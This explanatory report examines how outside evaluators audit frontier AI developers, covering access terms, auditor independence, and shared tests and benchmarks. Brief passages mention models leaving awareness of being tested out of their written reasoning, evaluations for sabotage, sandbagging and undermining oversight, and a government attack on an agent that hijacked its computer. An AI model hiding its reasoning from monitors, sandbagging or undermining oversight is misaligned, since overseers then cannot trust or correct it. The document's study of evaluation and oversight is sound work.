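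**Detectable reasoning.** Apollo therefore needs to know how reliably subversive reasoning can be detected before it can interpret a clean record of internal use. The fourth claim would be in doubt if monitors missed many known examples of subversion, or if a model acted subversively without any hint of it in its written reasoning. Models do leave relevant things out of that reasoning, as Heidari and colleagues found with awareness of being tested.

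### What Apollo can learn from employees, and what it can publish

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, though Apollo can suggest others. The evaluators have to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who contacts them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests that it is true or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an approved engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for one weekend, Apollo could check the monitor's records and report any gap as its own finding. If the records were unclear, it could ask OpenAI for an attestation and cite that. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited its conclusions,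 but it could not publish the engineer's account.

The rule has a sensible purpose, because the engineer might be mistaken, but it gives OpenAI a lot of control over facts that only its employees know. Even when OpenAI attests to something, readers should not treat the statement as Apollo's finding. Anthropic, for example, had to correct one of its answers to METR in 2025.

OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold data merely because the data might make the company look bad. It can ask Apollo to redact confidential information from a report, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. That restriction on redactions will be hard to enforce because a passage can be both confidential and embarrassing.

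Apollo's main protection is what it calls "meta-transparency", meaning it can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, and how any redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. It plans one report on training incentives and another on the other three claims, each including the questions it could not assess. UA.News reports that Apollo did not say when the pilot would begin. If the pilot began on the day of the announcement, it would end in mid-March 2027.

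### How the two companies' terms compare

METR has the broadest access at Anthropic, and Apollo has published the most detailed terms for OpenAI, so the table relies mainly on those two arrangements. METR does not accept payment for risk assessments, but AI companies give it free access to their models.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access to systems | METR sees roughly what internal risk teams see; SecureBio has a narrow assignment | Apollo sees what it needs for agreed claims, models and periods; METR's alignment work covers one training run |
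| Access to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR | Apollo can talk to approved employees, and to others only after involving OpenAI |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and, usually, model architecture | Information that OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Duration | METR's access began by 15 October 2026 | Apollo's pilot lasts four months |
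| Funding | METR takes no payment; Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly | METR takes no payment; Mowshowitz likens Goodfire's role to contract work |
| Right to publish | METR needs no approval; SecureBio does | Apollo will publish two reports, but has to follow the rule on information from employees |
| Redaction | Narrow categories defined in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
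| Disclosure of limits | METR can describe redactions and say whether they are justified | Apollo can explain its limits, the effect of redactions and any refused attestation |

Anthropic and OpenAI both let their main evaluators publish unfavourable conclusions and tell readers that information is missing. The two arrangements differ most in access. METR can follow a problem from one part of Anthropic to another, while Apollo may have to stop when a problem involves an OpenAI model, period or employee outside its agreement. OpenAI's grounds for redaction also look broader, since a company can regard almost anything about its internal work as confidential.

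### Do the terms meet Apollo's and OpenAI's own standards?

Apollo published its standards before it announced the pilot. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack the necessary access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims and report the results publicly.

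The pilot follows that design closely, with four claims and two public reports, and provides tools and computing power for independent tests. But its access is narrower than Apollo wanted. On 29 September Apollo had called for "employee-equivalent access", and two days later for deep and persistent access. It accepted a pilot limited to selected models, approved employees and four months, which it describes as an ambitious first step towards broader rights. A contract can't settle whether OpenAI will take the findings seriously, and that will become clear only when it has to respond to one it dislikes.

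A year earlier, in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI had given three aims for third-party assessments: validating safety claims, protecting against blind spots and increasing transparency. Apollo's four claims serve the first aim well, and public reports should increase transparency even if OpenAI redacts some evidence. The rules about employees are poorly suited to finding blind spots. OpenAI can easily approve employees it knows are relevant, but a blind spot may be known only to someone nobody thought to list.

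### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, made the same criticism to Boise State Public Radio. She said that talking to employees helps evaluators discover what they are missing, but only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to do so. She also said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. She suggested that someone who had no Slack access and could talk only to approved colleagues would hardly count as an employee.

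Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI researcher, was the company's technical contact for the two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He argues that embedded auditing can achieve its aims only if auditors get employee-level access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He thinks Altman overpromised in his September statement and that the company now wants to abandon the promise quietly. OpenAI had recently dismissed Korbak and two other safety employees, so he is hardly a neutral observer, but the published terms support his description of the access.

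Mowshowitz is more positive. He thinks OpenAI picked credible partners and gave them valuable investigations to do when nobody was forcing it to, but he agrees that the terms don't meet Altman's commitment. He also noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge. He hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access.

OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors and share what it learns. It says assessors can ask to talk to employees not on the approved list and request official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, says assessors get deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for checking key safety claims.

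These are fair reasons to begin with a pilot, but the pilot still doesn't give assessors the kind of access an employee has. Anthropic faced the same lack of standards and had announced much broader access for METR a month earlier. OpenAI could have said openly that it had decided to start with less than Altman promised. Still, the four assessors can examine unreleased models and training records that outsiders rarely saw before, and a well-defined assessment could produce firmer conclusions than open-ended access. Anthropic's arrangement is better as announced, but METR's published findings will be better evidence of how it works in practice.

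### Google, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers have made weaker commitments. Google, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) signed the White House Accord, but as of early December 2026 none appears to have announced evaluators with employee-like access. All three have given outsiders some access. METR has run pilot risk assessments with Google DeepMind and Meta, and xAI has given METR access to its models for evaluations and research. In May 2026, Apollo Research tested Meta's Muse Spark for sabotage, sandbagging and attempts to undermine oversight. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight.

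## Can an auditor be independent of the company it checks?

An auditor with excellent access may still write a gentler report than the evidence supports if the company can reward or punish it. The developer pays the firm that audits the hospital's 99% claim, so the firm may lose next year's contract if its report is harsh. The developer also chose the firm, and could have chosen one with a reputation for leniency. The firm may earn more from other business with the developer than from audits, and its staff may hope to work for the developer. Even an auditor that takes no money needs the developer's permission to test the next model.

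Even without a bribe, these pressures can lead an auditor to accept a narrow scope, believe a convenient explanation or put the worst finding in an appendix, perhaps without noticing its own bias. Brundage and colleagues point out that AI evaluators are especially exposed to these pressures because developers take part voluntarily and can refuse access to future models. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) describes an earlier letter that asked AI companies to let independent reviewers handle researchers' applications for access, partly so that companies would not select their own evaluators.

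### Why an honest certifier may reveal very little

*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) explains why even a certifier that never lies may tell buyers almost nothing. In the paper's model, a seller knows the quality of its product and buyers don't. A certifier can discover the quality at no cost. It first announces a fee and a disclosure rule, which may be to publish everything, only a pass or fail, or nothing except that the seller paid. The seller then decides whether to hire it. Buyers know the rule and compete with each other, so the price equals the quality they expect.

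The four developers from the earlier example have models that refuse 99%, 95%, 90% and 80% of dangerous requests. The hospital pays $1,000 per percentage point, and supplying the assistant costs nothing. This time the developers can't prove their refusal rates themselves, and there is only one certifier.

If the certifier publishes exact rates, it earns the most by charging $10,000. Three developers pay, for a total of $30,000, and the hospital correctly assumes that the one that doesn't pay has a rate of 80%. At a higher fee, at most one developer would pay.

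Now suppose the certifier gives the same certificate to anyone who pays $11,000. If the hospital assumes the worst about a developer without a certificate, it will offer that developer $80,000. It offers certified developers $91,000, the average value of the four products. After the fee they keep $80,000, the same as they would get without a certificate, and a fee one dollar lower would make paying the better choice. All four pay, and the certifier earns $44,000. It can't earn more under any rule, because the four products are worth $364,000 together and each developer can get $80,000 by refusing certification.

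The hospital has learned nothing. It pays the average price for products of average quality, so it hasn't been cheated, but the developer at 99% ends up with no more money than the one at 80%. Although Lizzeri treats quality as fixed, in practice a developer in this position would have little reason to pay for better safeguards.

A monopoly certifier does reveal some information when some products would do buyers more harm than good. Suppose the fourth assistant would cause the hospital a net loss of $40,000, and the hospital buys nothing without a certificate. If the certifier passed all four, their average value would be $61,000 and it could collect at most $244,000. If it rejects the harmful one, it can charge the other three $94,667 each, or $284,000 in total. It therefore sets a minimum standard and reveals only which products met it. The hospital avoids the harmful product but still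 can't tell a 99% assistant from a 90% one.

Lizzeri shows that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. In this example, a second certifier could offer to publish exact rates for $5,000. The developer at 99% would switch, because it would keep $94,000 instead of $80,000. The first certificate would then be worth less to the remaining three, and the best of them would have a reason to switch as well.

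This result depends on buyers knowing each certifier's rule. If the hospital can't tell a strict auditor from a lenient one, it can't favour developers who hire the strict one, and developers will prefer the lenient one. Competition may then make audits worse. In a policy framework, Anthropic (2026) uses the term "evaluator shopping" for companies looking for whoever will ask the least of them and judge them most generously.

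### What happened when Gujarat changed who chose and paid the auditors

The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit an audit every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports the results of a two-year test of a different system, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan conducted with the state's pollution regulator.

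The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly selected 233 for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. **Assignment.** The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. **Payment.** Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, so a plant could not withhold it.
3. **Back-checks.** Independent engineers visited a random sample of the plants soon after the auditors and repeated the same measurements.
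4. **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

The engineers also took readings at plants under the old system and found that 59% exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while auditors had reported only 7%. Many of the auditors' reported readings were just below the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so their incentives, and not just their character or skill, explain much of the difference.

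More honest reports also led the plants to pollute less, which is the study's most encouraging result. Average emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary among plants. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved severe penalties, such as closure, for extreme violations.

But the researchers introduced the first three changes together, so the experiment can't show what each would have achieved alone. If random assignment caused most of the effect, for example, paying auditors from a central fund would achieve much less by itself.

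### Could a few AI companies copy it?

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. Five developers can pay into a fund as easily as 473 factories can, and an evaluator would no longer lose its fee by displeasing a developer.

Random assignment is harder because AI evaluators specialise, whereas Gujarat had many auditors who could all take the same measurements. A lottery might send Apollo, which concentrates on deception, to judge a pathogen filter. If the organisers drew only from qualified evaluators with no conflicts of interest, they might have just two or three to choose from. With two, a developer would still get its favourite half the time. The same few evaluators would also assess the same developers repeatedly, so they would still have to think about future access.

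A second auditor could recheck a sample of the first one's work. Suppose the first auditor misreports 10 of 100 test results, and the second repeats 20 of the tests, chosen at random. The second auditor has about a 90% chance of repeating at least one test that was misreported. Rechecking works well for the hospital's refusal rate, provided the developer preserves the exact model and settings. It works less well for a judgment such as "the risk of sabotage is very low", because two honest experts may disagree. For such judgments, paying auditors to agree with each other would be a mistake, because they would earn more by guessing the conventional answer than by reporting an unusual danger.

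The factories also had a regulator to fear. Developers would have less reason to fix the problems that honest evaluators found if nobody imposed a penalty or refused to buy.

### Enron and the limits of reform

Financial auditors had far more developed standards than AI evaluators have now, but they failed badly at Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work.

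Enron hid losses by trading with partnerships that its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, controlled. Some of these deals were supposed to protect Enron against falls in the value of its investments, but the entities that promised to cover the losses depended heavily on Enron's own shares for their money. When the investments and the shares fell together, the entities could not pay, yet Enron's accounts did not show the losses. The Powers Report (2002), by a special committee of Enron's board, found that this had inflated earnings by almost $1 billion in little more than a year.

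The same report found that Andersen had billed Enron $5.7 million for advice on transactions with the partnerships, on top of its normal audit fees. Andersen was therefore auditing deals that it had been paid to help with. In February 2001, its partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that annual fees could reach $100 million, and decided to keep it. Around the same time, Carl Bass, an Andersen accounting expert, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and Andersen removed him from work on Enron. Andersen claimed that Enron had concealed some facts from it. That may be true, but Andersen already knew enough to have reason to worry.

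Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The law barred auditors of listed companies from selling those clients many other services. It made independent board members, instead of managers, responsible for hiring and paying the auditor. It required a one-year wait before members of an audit team could take certain senior finance jobs at the client. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors and can punish them.

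These measures dealt with the most obvious conflicts at Enron, but the audited company still chooses and pays its auditor. Inspections haven't made audits reliably good, either. In 2023 the PCAOB found that 46% of the audits it inspected lacked enough evidence for the auditor's opinion. That figure probably exaggerates the problem, because inspectors choose risky audits and a poorly supported opinion can still be correct.

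Future jobs also created a conflict of interest for the inspectors. The accounting firm KPMG hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect, which let it improve the files in advance. American regulators fined KPMG $50 million in 2019. A body that inspects AI evaluators would need protection against the same conflict, since its staff would have skills that both evaluators and developers want.

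### METR takes no payment but still needs access

METR refuses payment from AI companies and also refuses money from their executives. It relies on donors, and its donation page says it can't accept gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. This restriction matters because many of these employees are rich enough to be major donors in a company's place. METR's *Why donate?* says independent funding lets the group choose the most promising research and helps keep that research accurate.

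Critics still doubt METR's independence. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, is among those who have pointed to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to AFP. A ban on donations does not address personal ties, which can also influence judgment. However, METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence, including the survey of 16 employees, and that criticism is a better sign of independence than a funding policy.

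METR's unpaid work also shows how a company can influence an evaluator without paying it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, although METR approved the final text. Reviewing a draft catches errors and protects secrets, but an evaluator that hopes to test the company's next model may find it easier to accept softer wording than to argue.

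Employees can come under pressure too. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, two of the three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn believe it was because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and attributes the dismissals to violations of its rules on sensitive information. One of the dismissed employees, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, an evaluator will learn less if employees believe that talking to it is dangerous.

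### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Anthropic chose Accenture, a very different organisation, as its first embedded evaluator. It announced on 18 September 2026 that Accenture would test its models and safeguards, with Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity.

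Anthropic and Accenture already did a lot of business together. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In December 2025, the companies announced a joint business group to help clients adopt Claude. Fudzilla reported that the group would include 30,000 Accenture staff trained to use Claude and would first pursue closely regulated sectors, including healthcare.

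Suppose the hospital's assistant ran on Claude. One part of Accenture might advise the hospital to buy it while another part checked whether it was safe. If the evaluators wrote a damaging report, Accenture could lose its evaluation contract and also sales to hospitals. Faculty's evaluators might resist that pressure, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether they had. American securities rules generally forbid a financial auditor from having this kind of direct business relationship with a listed company it audits.

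Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) cites Accenture's knowledge of how businesses and governments use AI as one reason for the arrangement. It also acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly because it considers the work important and urgent, but it wants the money to come from pooled or government sources in the long term. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* adds that the deal is not exclusive, so Anthropic can appoint other evaluators and Accenture can work for other developers.

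Urgency is a good reason to pay for evaluation before a public fund exists, but it doesn't explain why the evaluator had to be a major business partner. Anthropic's own June framework would require evaluators to have no financial interest in the developer. Accenture's stake in selling Claude is at least close to a financial interest, though whether it counts as one depends on the definition.

More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on the day of the announcement, calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". AFP reports that the letter set three minimum conditions: frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on its findings.

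METR meets the condition on payment through its funding policy, and nothing in its published arrangements suggests that it fails the other two. Accenture fails the condition on other business, but there is no public sign that Anthropic governs Accenture or that Accenture's fee depends on its findings.

An evaluator could meet the letter's condition on payment and still have a strong financial reason to please the company. For example, an evaluator might have a 90% chance of winning a $20 million contract extension, and a critical report might reduce that chance to 60%. Publishing the report would then cost the evaluator $6 million on average, even though no clause in the contract mentions findings.

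### What each remedy would cost

Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the White House Accord calls for independent assessment without defining independence, the assessor's qualifications or how to handle conflicts of interest. She wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start and warns against letting a firm judge controls it helped to design. Her company sells such assessments and would gain from stricter standards, but Andersen's work for Enron supports her warning.

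Disclosure is cheap, but it leaves the conflict in place. The remedies in the table go further.

| Remedy | Pressure it reduces | Main cost | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees | Fear of losing one company's payments | A levy on developers, and staff to run the fund | Dependence on the industry as a whole |
| Assignment by a third party | Choice of a lenient auditor | Some poor matches of skill; developers must trust evaluators they didn't choose | Dependence on access and goodwill |
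| Cooling-off periods | Hope of a job with the developer | Fewer recruits and lost earnings for staff who have to wait | Job offers after the wait ends |
| Accreditation | Choice of an unqualified auditor | Examinations, fees and delay, which burden small organisations most | Pressure on qualified auditors |
| Inspection of auditors | All of them, if inspectors can detect biased work | A second expert team with secure access | Pressure on the inspectors |

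**Pooled fees** need not be large. A 0.1% levy on a developer's annual revenue of $20 billion would raise $20 million, enough for 20 AAL-2 audits at the minimum price Brundage and colleagues estimate. Deciding who controls the fund is harder. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that developers create the fund through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body. Such a fund could start quickly, but developers might influence who gets the money.

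Government control would not remove all of the industry's influence. A reader argues in a letter responding to the BMJ article *Pathways to independence* that industry fees undermine regulators' independence. The reader puts these fees at 65% of the funding for American regulation of human medicines and about 90% of the European Medicines Agency's budget. But a pool does at least prevent one company from punishing one evaluator, which was the problem in Gujarat.

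Insurers could pay instead. Brundage and colleagues like this idea because an insurer loses money if an audit understates the risk. But insurers that exclude AI-related harm have no reason to pay for audits of it. Brundage and colleagues decline to recommend any payment model until there is more evidence.

**Assignment by a third party** would work best if evaluators had public track records. Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators, for example on the rigour of their public reasoning, and assign highly rated ones to developers at random in high-stakes cases. Public track records would also help buyers tell strict evaluators from lenient ones, as they can in Lizzeri's model.

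Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods in both directions, so a developer's employee would also have to wait after leaving before becoming an auditor. That makes sense when the person might have to judge a former team's work. But people who have recently left a developer often know best where to look for problems. Barring them only from audits of their former employer would lose less expertise than barring them from all audits.

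**Accreditation** could show the hospital that an evaluator is competent. Brundage and colleagues propose several grades, with endorsements for specialties, so an organisation qualified to test pathogen safeguards would not automatically be qualified to examine computer security. But a certificate can't guarantee honesty. Citizens for Science in Pesticide Regulation's *Open Letter to Health Commissioner Kyriakides* (2020) cites fraud in regulatory safety tests at an officially certified Hamburg laboratory. The case illustrates why someone has to keep checking evaluators' work after certifying them, although the letter comes from a campaign coalition and a single case can't establish how common such fraud is.

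**Inspection** would provide that check. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke accreditation. Inspectors would have to see some of the developer's confidential evidence to judge whether an evaluator interpreted it fairly. Each additional team with access increases the risk of leaks, and the developer would probably resist.

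Every remedy except pooled fees also uses up or excludes qualified people, of whom there are very few. At the start of 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 employees and Apollo 15 to 20, while the UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. Unless Apollo has grown, the six people it promised to OpenAI would be about a third of its staff.

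This shortage is the best argument for involving Accenture, which can hire and train people on a scale that METR and Apollo can't match. Accenture could help without evaluating Anthropic, for example by training staff for other evaluators or by checking a developer whose products it doesn't sell. Pooled payment could begin even sooner, because it wouldn't take evaluators away from their work. Random assignment and routine inspections will be difficult until there are enough qualified evaluators.

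## What can shared test sites and common tests settle?

Qualified evaluators are scarce, and writing a new test for every audit wastes their time. They could build one test and run it on every developer's system. A common test would let the hospital compare the assistants on offer, which separate private audits rarely allow. But the results can mislead every buyer at once if somebody leaks the questions or scores the answers badly.

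### What a common test adds

Suppose two developers hire different auditors. One auditor reports that its client's model refused 99.2% of dangerous requests, and the other reports 98.7%. A hospital comparing the models can't tell whether the first is safer or its auditor asked easier questions. If both models answer the same questions under the same rules, the difficulty of the questions can't explain the gap.

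Even when two models are given the same test, chance might explain the difference between their scores. If one model fails 0.8% of 1,000 questions and the other fails 1.3%, they have 8 and 13 failures, and two equally safe models would often differ by that much. With 10,000 questions, the same rates would mean 80 and 130 failures, a difference that would very rarely happen by chance.

Developers can more easily afford a long test if they share it. As a hypothetical example, if experts charged $2 million to write a good set of pathogen questions, five developers who each commissioned their own would spend $10 million in total. If they shared one set, each would pay $400,000 plus the cost of running it. They could spend some of the savings on replacing old questions.

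A neutral party should hold the test questions so that no developer can train its model on them. The questions are hard to keep secret when the model runs on the developer's servers, because the developer could record them. The neutral party can retire questions after a few uses, require the developer to promise not to look at them, or use protected computing, which hides data from the computer's owner.

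Like a private audit, a common test still leaves the hospital to check its own installation.

### Government testers

The UK's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, test models from several developers, sometimes before release. Developers take part voluntarily. The institutes choose and run the tests, then tell the developer what they found, ideally early enough for the developer to fix any problems. They keep some methods secret so that developers can't prepare for them. When AISI described its approach in 2024, it said that it did not aim to declare any system safe.

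OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes what the two government bodies found. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate websites for its user, and later attacked the released version. It found two new security flaws and built an attack that worked about half the time. A successful attacker could control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

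These tests made the products safer, but a buyer learns much less from them than the developer does. Brundage and colleagues say that developers usually grant non-public access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. If an institute publishes nothing about the hospital's assistant, the hospital can't tell whether the assistant passed, failed or was never tested.

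Government testers have no product to sell, but they depend on political support. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months in the job, leaving the agency without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

### Developers who test each other

Rival developers have the expertise and computing power to test each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, with some outside filters switched off. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. They published their findings at the same time in August.

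Some of OpenAI's tests measured how often models invent facts. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, whereas o3 and o4-mini declined far fewer and gave more false answers. A hospital that is mainly worried about false information would prefer the Claude models' pattern, but a model that declines most questions is of little use to a doctor. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than o3 or the Claude models to cooperate with simulated users who asked for harmful help.

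A company testing a rival's models has a motive to find faults that a paid auditor might overlook, but also to exaggerate them, or to go easy on a rival that will soon test its models in return. The comparison can be biased even if the testers are honest, because each company has already used its own tests to improve its own models. The exercise was therefore not strictly a common test. It also could not delay a release, because the models were already on sale.

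In September 2026, Elon Musk suggested a more ambitious version, in which four big American developers and several Chinese ones would let competitors test their models before release (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). More participants would make it harder for two companies to trade lenient reviews, but each company would have to let competitors examine an unreleased product.

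### A common safety benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed test with a fixed scoring method. MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, launched one in December 2024 called AILuminate, which is close to what the hospital needs. It sends a model thousands of requests in 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, weapons capable of mass harm, suicide, and bad medical or legal advice. MLCommons keeps the official questions secret and offers developers a separate practice set. A group of AI models grades the answers against a written standard.

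Buyers see one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent. Only Excellent has a fixed limit, fewer than 0.1% unacceptable answers. The other grades compare the model with reference models. A model rated Good gives between half and one and a half times as many unacceptable answers as the reference, so if the reference fails 2% of the time, a Good model could fail 3% of the time. The hospital therefore can't use the grade to check its 99% claim, though it can use it to compare products.

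The first version also sends each request as a single message, so it would miss an attacker who rewords a request after every refusal or spreads it over ten innocent-looking conversations.

| | Who picks the test | Who runs it | Who sees the results | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI and CAISI | The institute, within the access the developer grants | The institute | The institute and the developer | The institute publishes some results, on terms that are usually private |
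| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | Each company, for the other's models | The same company | Both companies, then the public | Each company published its findings about the other |
| AILuminate | MLCommons | MLCommons, for official grades | MLCommons, and the public once it posts a grade | MLCommons issues the official grades |

### Leaked questions and selective submission

A model can pass a test because it has seen the questions. Suppose the hospital's assistant fails to refuse 1.2% of dangerous requests, so the 99% claim is false. A common test has 1,000 questions, but 300 of them leaked into the model's training data and it learned to refuse those. It will fail about 8 of the other 700, score 99.2% and pass. This can happen without cheating, because developers collect training data from the internet, where people discuss and copy test questions.

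The test's owner can look for leaks by comparing a model's scores on old and new questions of equal difficulty. A model that does much better on the old ones was probably trained on them or on very similar questions.

Even when test questions are secret, a developer can enter many versions of a model and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found this on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The site let some developers test versions privately and withdraw the results. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis and defended private testing as helpful to developers.

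Chatbot Arena measures what users like, not safety, but selective submission would distort a safety test in the same way. Suppose a model fails on 1.5% of dangerous requests, and the hospital accepts any model with no more than 10 failures on 1,000 questions. A single version has about a 12% chance of passing by luck. If the developer submits 27 equally unsafe versions and their results vary independently, the chance that at least one passes is more than 95%.

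A test site can prevent this by making developers register each entry in advance and publishing every official result. Developers may object that this discourages them from testing early versions, so the site could also offer private practice runs on separate questions, as AILuminate does.

### Faulty scoring

A common test can also reject correct answers. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies long used to advertise their models' skill. Automated checks test whether a model's code works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had faulty checks that rejected correct code. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

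Together, the two faults can reverse a ranking, because a model that writes correct code may fail a faulty check that another model passes by reproducing a memorized solution. OpenAI had picked problems that models struggled with, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the rest.

OpenAI could run this audit because the problems were public. Secret questions are harder to leak, but outsiders can't check them for mistakes. The people who run a safety test could let a few independent experts inspect the questions in use, and publish retired questions along with how each answer was scored.

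### The same model with two scores

The software around a model, which evaluators call a harness, can change the model's score more than switching to a new model would. The harness presents each task, controls how much of the earlier work the model can still see, and carries out the model's actions.

One example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve in full. It tests capability, not safety. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer. On the same day, it scored 99.9% on the foundation's Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for managing what the model keeps in its context.

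| Harness | Score | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, the same for every developer | 62.7% | How does Astra compare with other models under equal conditions? |
| Provider Adapter, with OpenAI's features | 99.9% | What can Astra do with its developer's own features? |

Both figures can be correct, and each would mislead a reader who wanted the other. The standard harness is fairer for ranking models. A safety evaluator who wants to know the worst a model could do needs the stronger harness, because a claim that a model can't help design a pathogen gives little assurance if it holds only when the model works with poor software. The hospital should ask for results from the software it will use. Anyone who publishes a score should name the harness as well as the model.

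### The plan for an industry standards body

None of these arrangements gives buyers a test that every leading developer must take. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led body to test the most advanced models before release. He wants it to resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which sets and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, explains that the industry funds FINRA and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

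The US-led testing body proposed by Demis Hassabis would cover American and foreign models, whether or not their developers publish the weights. PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models* says it would test for dangerous abilities, cybersecurity risks and ways around safeguards. Reviews would be voluntary at first and might later become a condition of selling in the market. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* adds that the body could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous.

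Other industry leaders preferred different forms of oversight. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block releases from the agency's first day. Altman wanted an international forum, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). By then the plan was losing its government supervisor. A draft White House order had failed to win enough support inside the administration, so the three companies decided to go ahead alone (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly advised President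 Trump against the idea (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026).

The details come mostly from unnamed people who spoke to the technology news site The Information. They gave the tentative name as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and a launch date of late 2026 or early 2027. The fullest account of its planned work, from 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, lists these tasks:

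- support outside testing before release
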